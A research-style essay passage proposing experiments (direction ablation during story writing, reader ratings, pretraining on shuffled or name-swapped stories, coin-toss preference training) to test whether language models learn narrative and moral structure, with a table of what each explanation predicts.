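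Konrad and colleagues tested the effect of framing on judgement in the tuned Gemma model by removing the four main directions in which sympathetic and condemning texts differ. They first excluded anything that lay along the direction for "Yes" versus "No", so that they weren't simply deleting the answer. The effect of framing shrank by 82 per cent at layers 20 and 25, compared with at most 23 per cent when they removed random sets of four directions.

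For stories, the model would write from the same prompts with a "harm to a victim" direction unchanged, strengthened or removed, and with a random direction removed for comparison. Readers who don't know which version they are reading would report what they themselves felt.

The largest similar study is by Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, including zero. They collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people, more than twice as many as the crossed experiment needs. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average rating for fear rose from 0.85 without steering to 4.80 at full strength, and for disgust it rose from 0.75 to 4.86. The rating for surprise didn't rise. Stronger steering made the texts harder to understand, although they stayed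 readable under moderate steering.

Diallo and colleagues deliberately asked readers which emotion the text conveyed, not which emotion it caused. They also defined emotion as style, a way of saying something that doesn't change the content. Their result is good evidence that people notice steered wording, but it doesn't show that steering can make a story more frightening. All their readers were native English speakers, and 62 per cent identified with Western or European culture, 28 per cent with African culture and 4 per cent with Asian culture.

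Smaller studies measured much the same thing. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), the five raters were the researchers themselves, who chose which of two texts expressed an emotion more strongly. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) had Llama 3 70B write 80 single sentences while they steered it towards joy or anger. Three raters who didn't know the conditions scored the emotional tone from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The joyful sentences averaged 7.29 and the angry ones 1.08. However, only about half of the "words" in the angry sentences were English words, and roughly 40 per cent of those were expletives, so the anger that readers would recognise in them was almost entirely a surface effect.

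Steering often damages text in less obvious ways too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a coherence score of 49.3 for steered text, compared with about 88 for text produced by prompting for the same behaviour. In one example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), a steered answer became chatty and included a joking aside. If readers of a steered story felt less sympathy, they might simply have been confused or put off by the tone.

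Retelling each story in flat prose before anyone rates it would also deal with much of this. The writers who do the retelling should not know which condition each story came from. If removing the direction still lowers readers' sympathy, the removal must have changed the events or how the story presents them. If the difference disappears, the direction affected only the wording.

### Training with and without stories

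Steering can show which patterns a model uses but not where it learned them. To find that out, researchers would need to train small models that are identical except for their training text.

The simplest version of the test removes stories, or moralising text, from the training data and puts in the same amount of other writing. Removing stories also removes most dialogue and much of the vocabulary of feeling, and the model might fail for lack of those instead. Filters also miss some stories. If a fifth of a ten-billion-token collection is narrative and a filter catches 95 per cent of it, the "story-free" model is still trained on 100 million tokens of stories, the equivalent of a thousand novels.

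A cleaner test would be to train one model on intact stories and another on the same stories with their sentences in random order. Both models would train on the same words equally often, but only the intact stories show which event leads to which. Shuffling also disrupts pronouns and ordinary coherence, so a third model should train on intact stories and shuffled encyclopedia articles as a control. To test for moral patterns, researchers could leave the harmful act unchanged and swap the wrongdoer's and victim's names in the aftermath of half the stories. Sympathy would then go to the wrongdoer as often as to the victim, so the moral vocabulary would remain but would no longer be connected to who harmed whom.

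Roland and So's comparison of BERT with and without fiction is a step in this direction, but the gains it found weren't in forecasting readers' reactions. Li, Kapadia and colleagues gave existing models further training on human stories. In some settings this brought the rhythm of suspense or humour closer to the human one, but coherence fell by up to 30 per cent. Such an experiment shows the effect of extra stories on a model already trained on a great many. A language model also scored the results, because readers disagreed so much that using people to compare the methods would have been too expensive. When the researchers checked these scores against ten readers, differences of less than 10 points out of 100 were hard to distinguish in the human ratings.

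If the models are small, even the one trained on intact stories may fail the name-swap test, so researchers should first confirm that it passes. They should also repeat each training run from several random starting points.

Testing the approval explanation requires a similar experiment in later training. Two copies of one base model would train on the same pairs of answers, one with people's real choices and the other with choices made by tossing a coin. If the ability comes from approval, only the copy trained on real choices should improve on the base model.

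### What each explanation predicts

The table again takes each explanation in a fairly pure form, with "open" where it allows either result.

| Test | Learned structure | Surface imitation | Training on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the names in flat prose | Forecast captures most of the human change | Forecast does little better than word counts | Open |
| Repeat this with the base model, after a few worked examples | Nearly as good as the tuned model | Poor before and after tuning | Poor before tuning, better afterwards |
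| Train a probe for the wronged character on vivid texts and test it on flat ones | Accuracy mostly holds | Accuracy falls towards chance | Open |
| Remove that direction while the model writes, then flatten the prose | Readers feel less sympathy than after removal of a random direction | No difference | Open |
| Pretrain on stories with shuffled sentences | Model loses its sensitivity to the order of events | Hardly any change | Hardly any change, if later training is the same |
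| Pretrain on stories with sympathy reassigned at random | Model can't forecast whom readers will side with | Hardly any change | Hardly any change, if later training is the same |
| Replace raters' choices with coin tosses | Forecasts hardly change | Mainly the tone changes | Model does no better than the base model |

The base-model and coin-toss tests are the most useful for separating approval from the other explanations, while the flat-prose tests separate structure from imitation. Mixed results seem quite likely. For example, if a base model captured 40 per cent of the structural effect and its tuned version captured 80 per cent, both pretraining and later training would have contributed.

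### What no such test can show

The crossed design works only for structures that a writer can change while keeping the words, such as the order of sentences or which name goes where. Removing a character's slow growth from a novel would also change its vocabulary, so a model could pass every test in the table and still have learned little about how long stories work.

A model that captured 80 per cent of the effect might reach its forecasts by a very different process from the one that produces sympathy in people. Xu and colleagues call their claims "diagnostic rather than ontological", meaning that their probes test how reliably a model behaves, not whether it has genuine ethical understanding.

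No result from these tests would show that the model feels anything. Predicting that readers will pity Dana requires information about readers, and people often predict feelings they don't share. Asking the model wouldn't settle the question either, because its training text is full of first-person accounts of grief, and later training shapes how it talks about itself.

The name swap directly tests whether the model understands the story, if "understand" means responding correctly to who harmed whom in any wording. But the results may not settle the question if understanding means connecting words with people's intentions, as Bender and Koller require, or having some experience of what the words describe.
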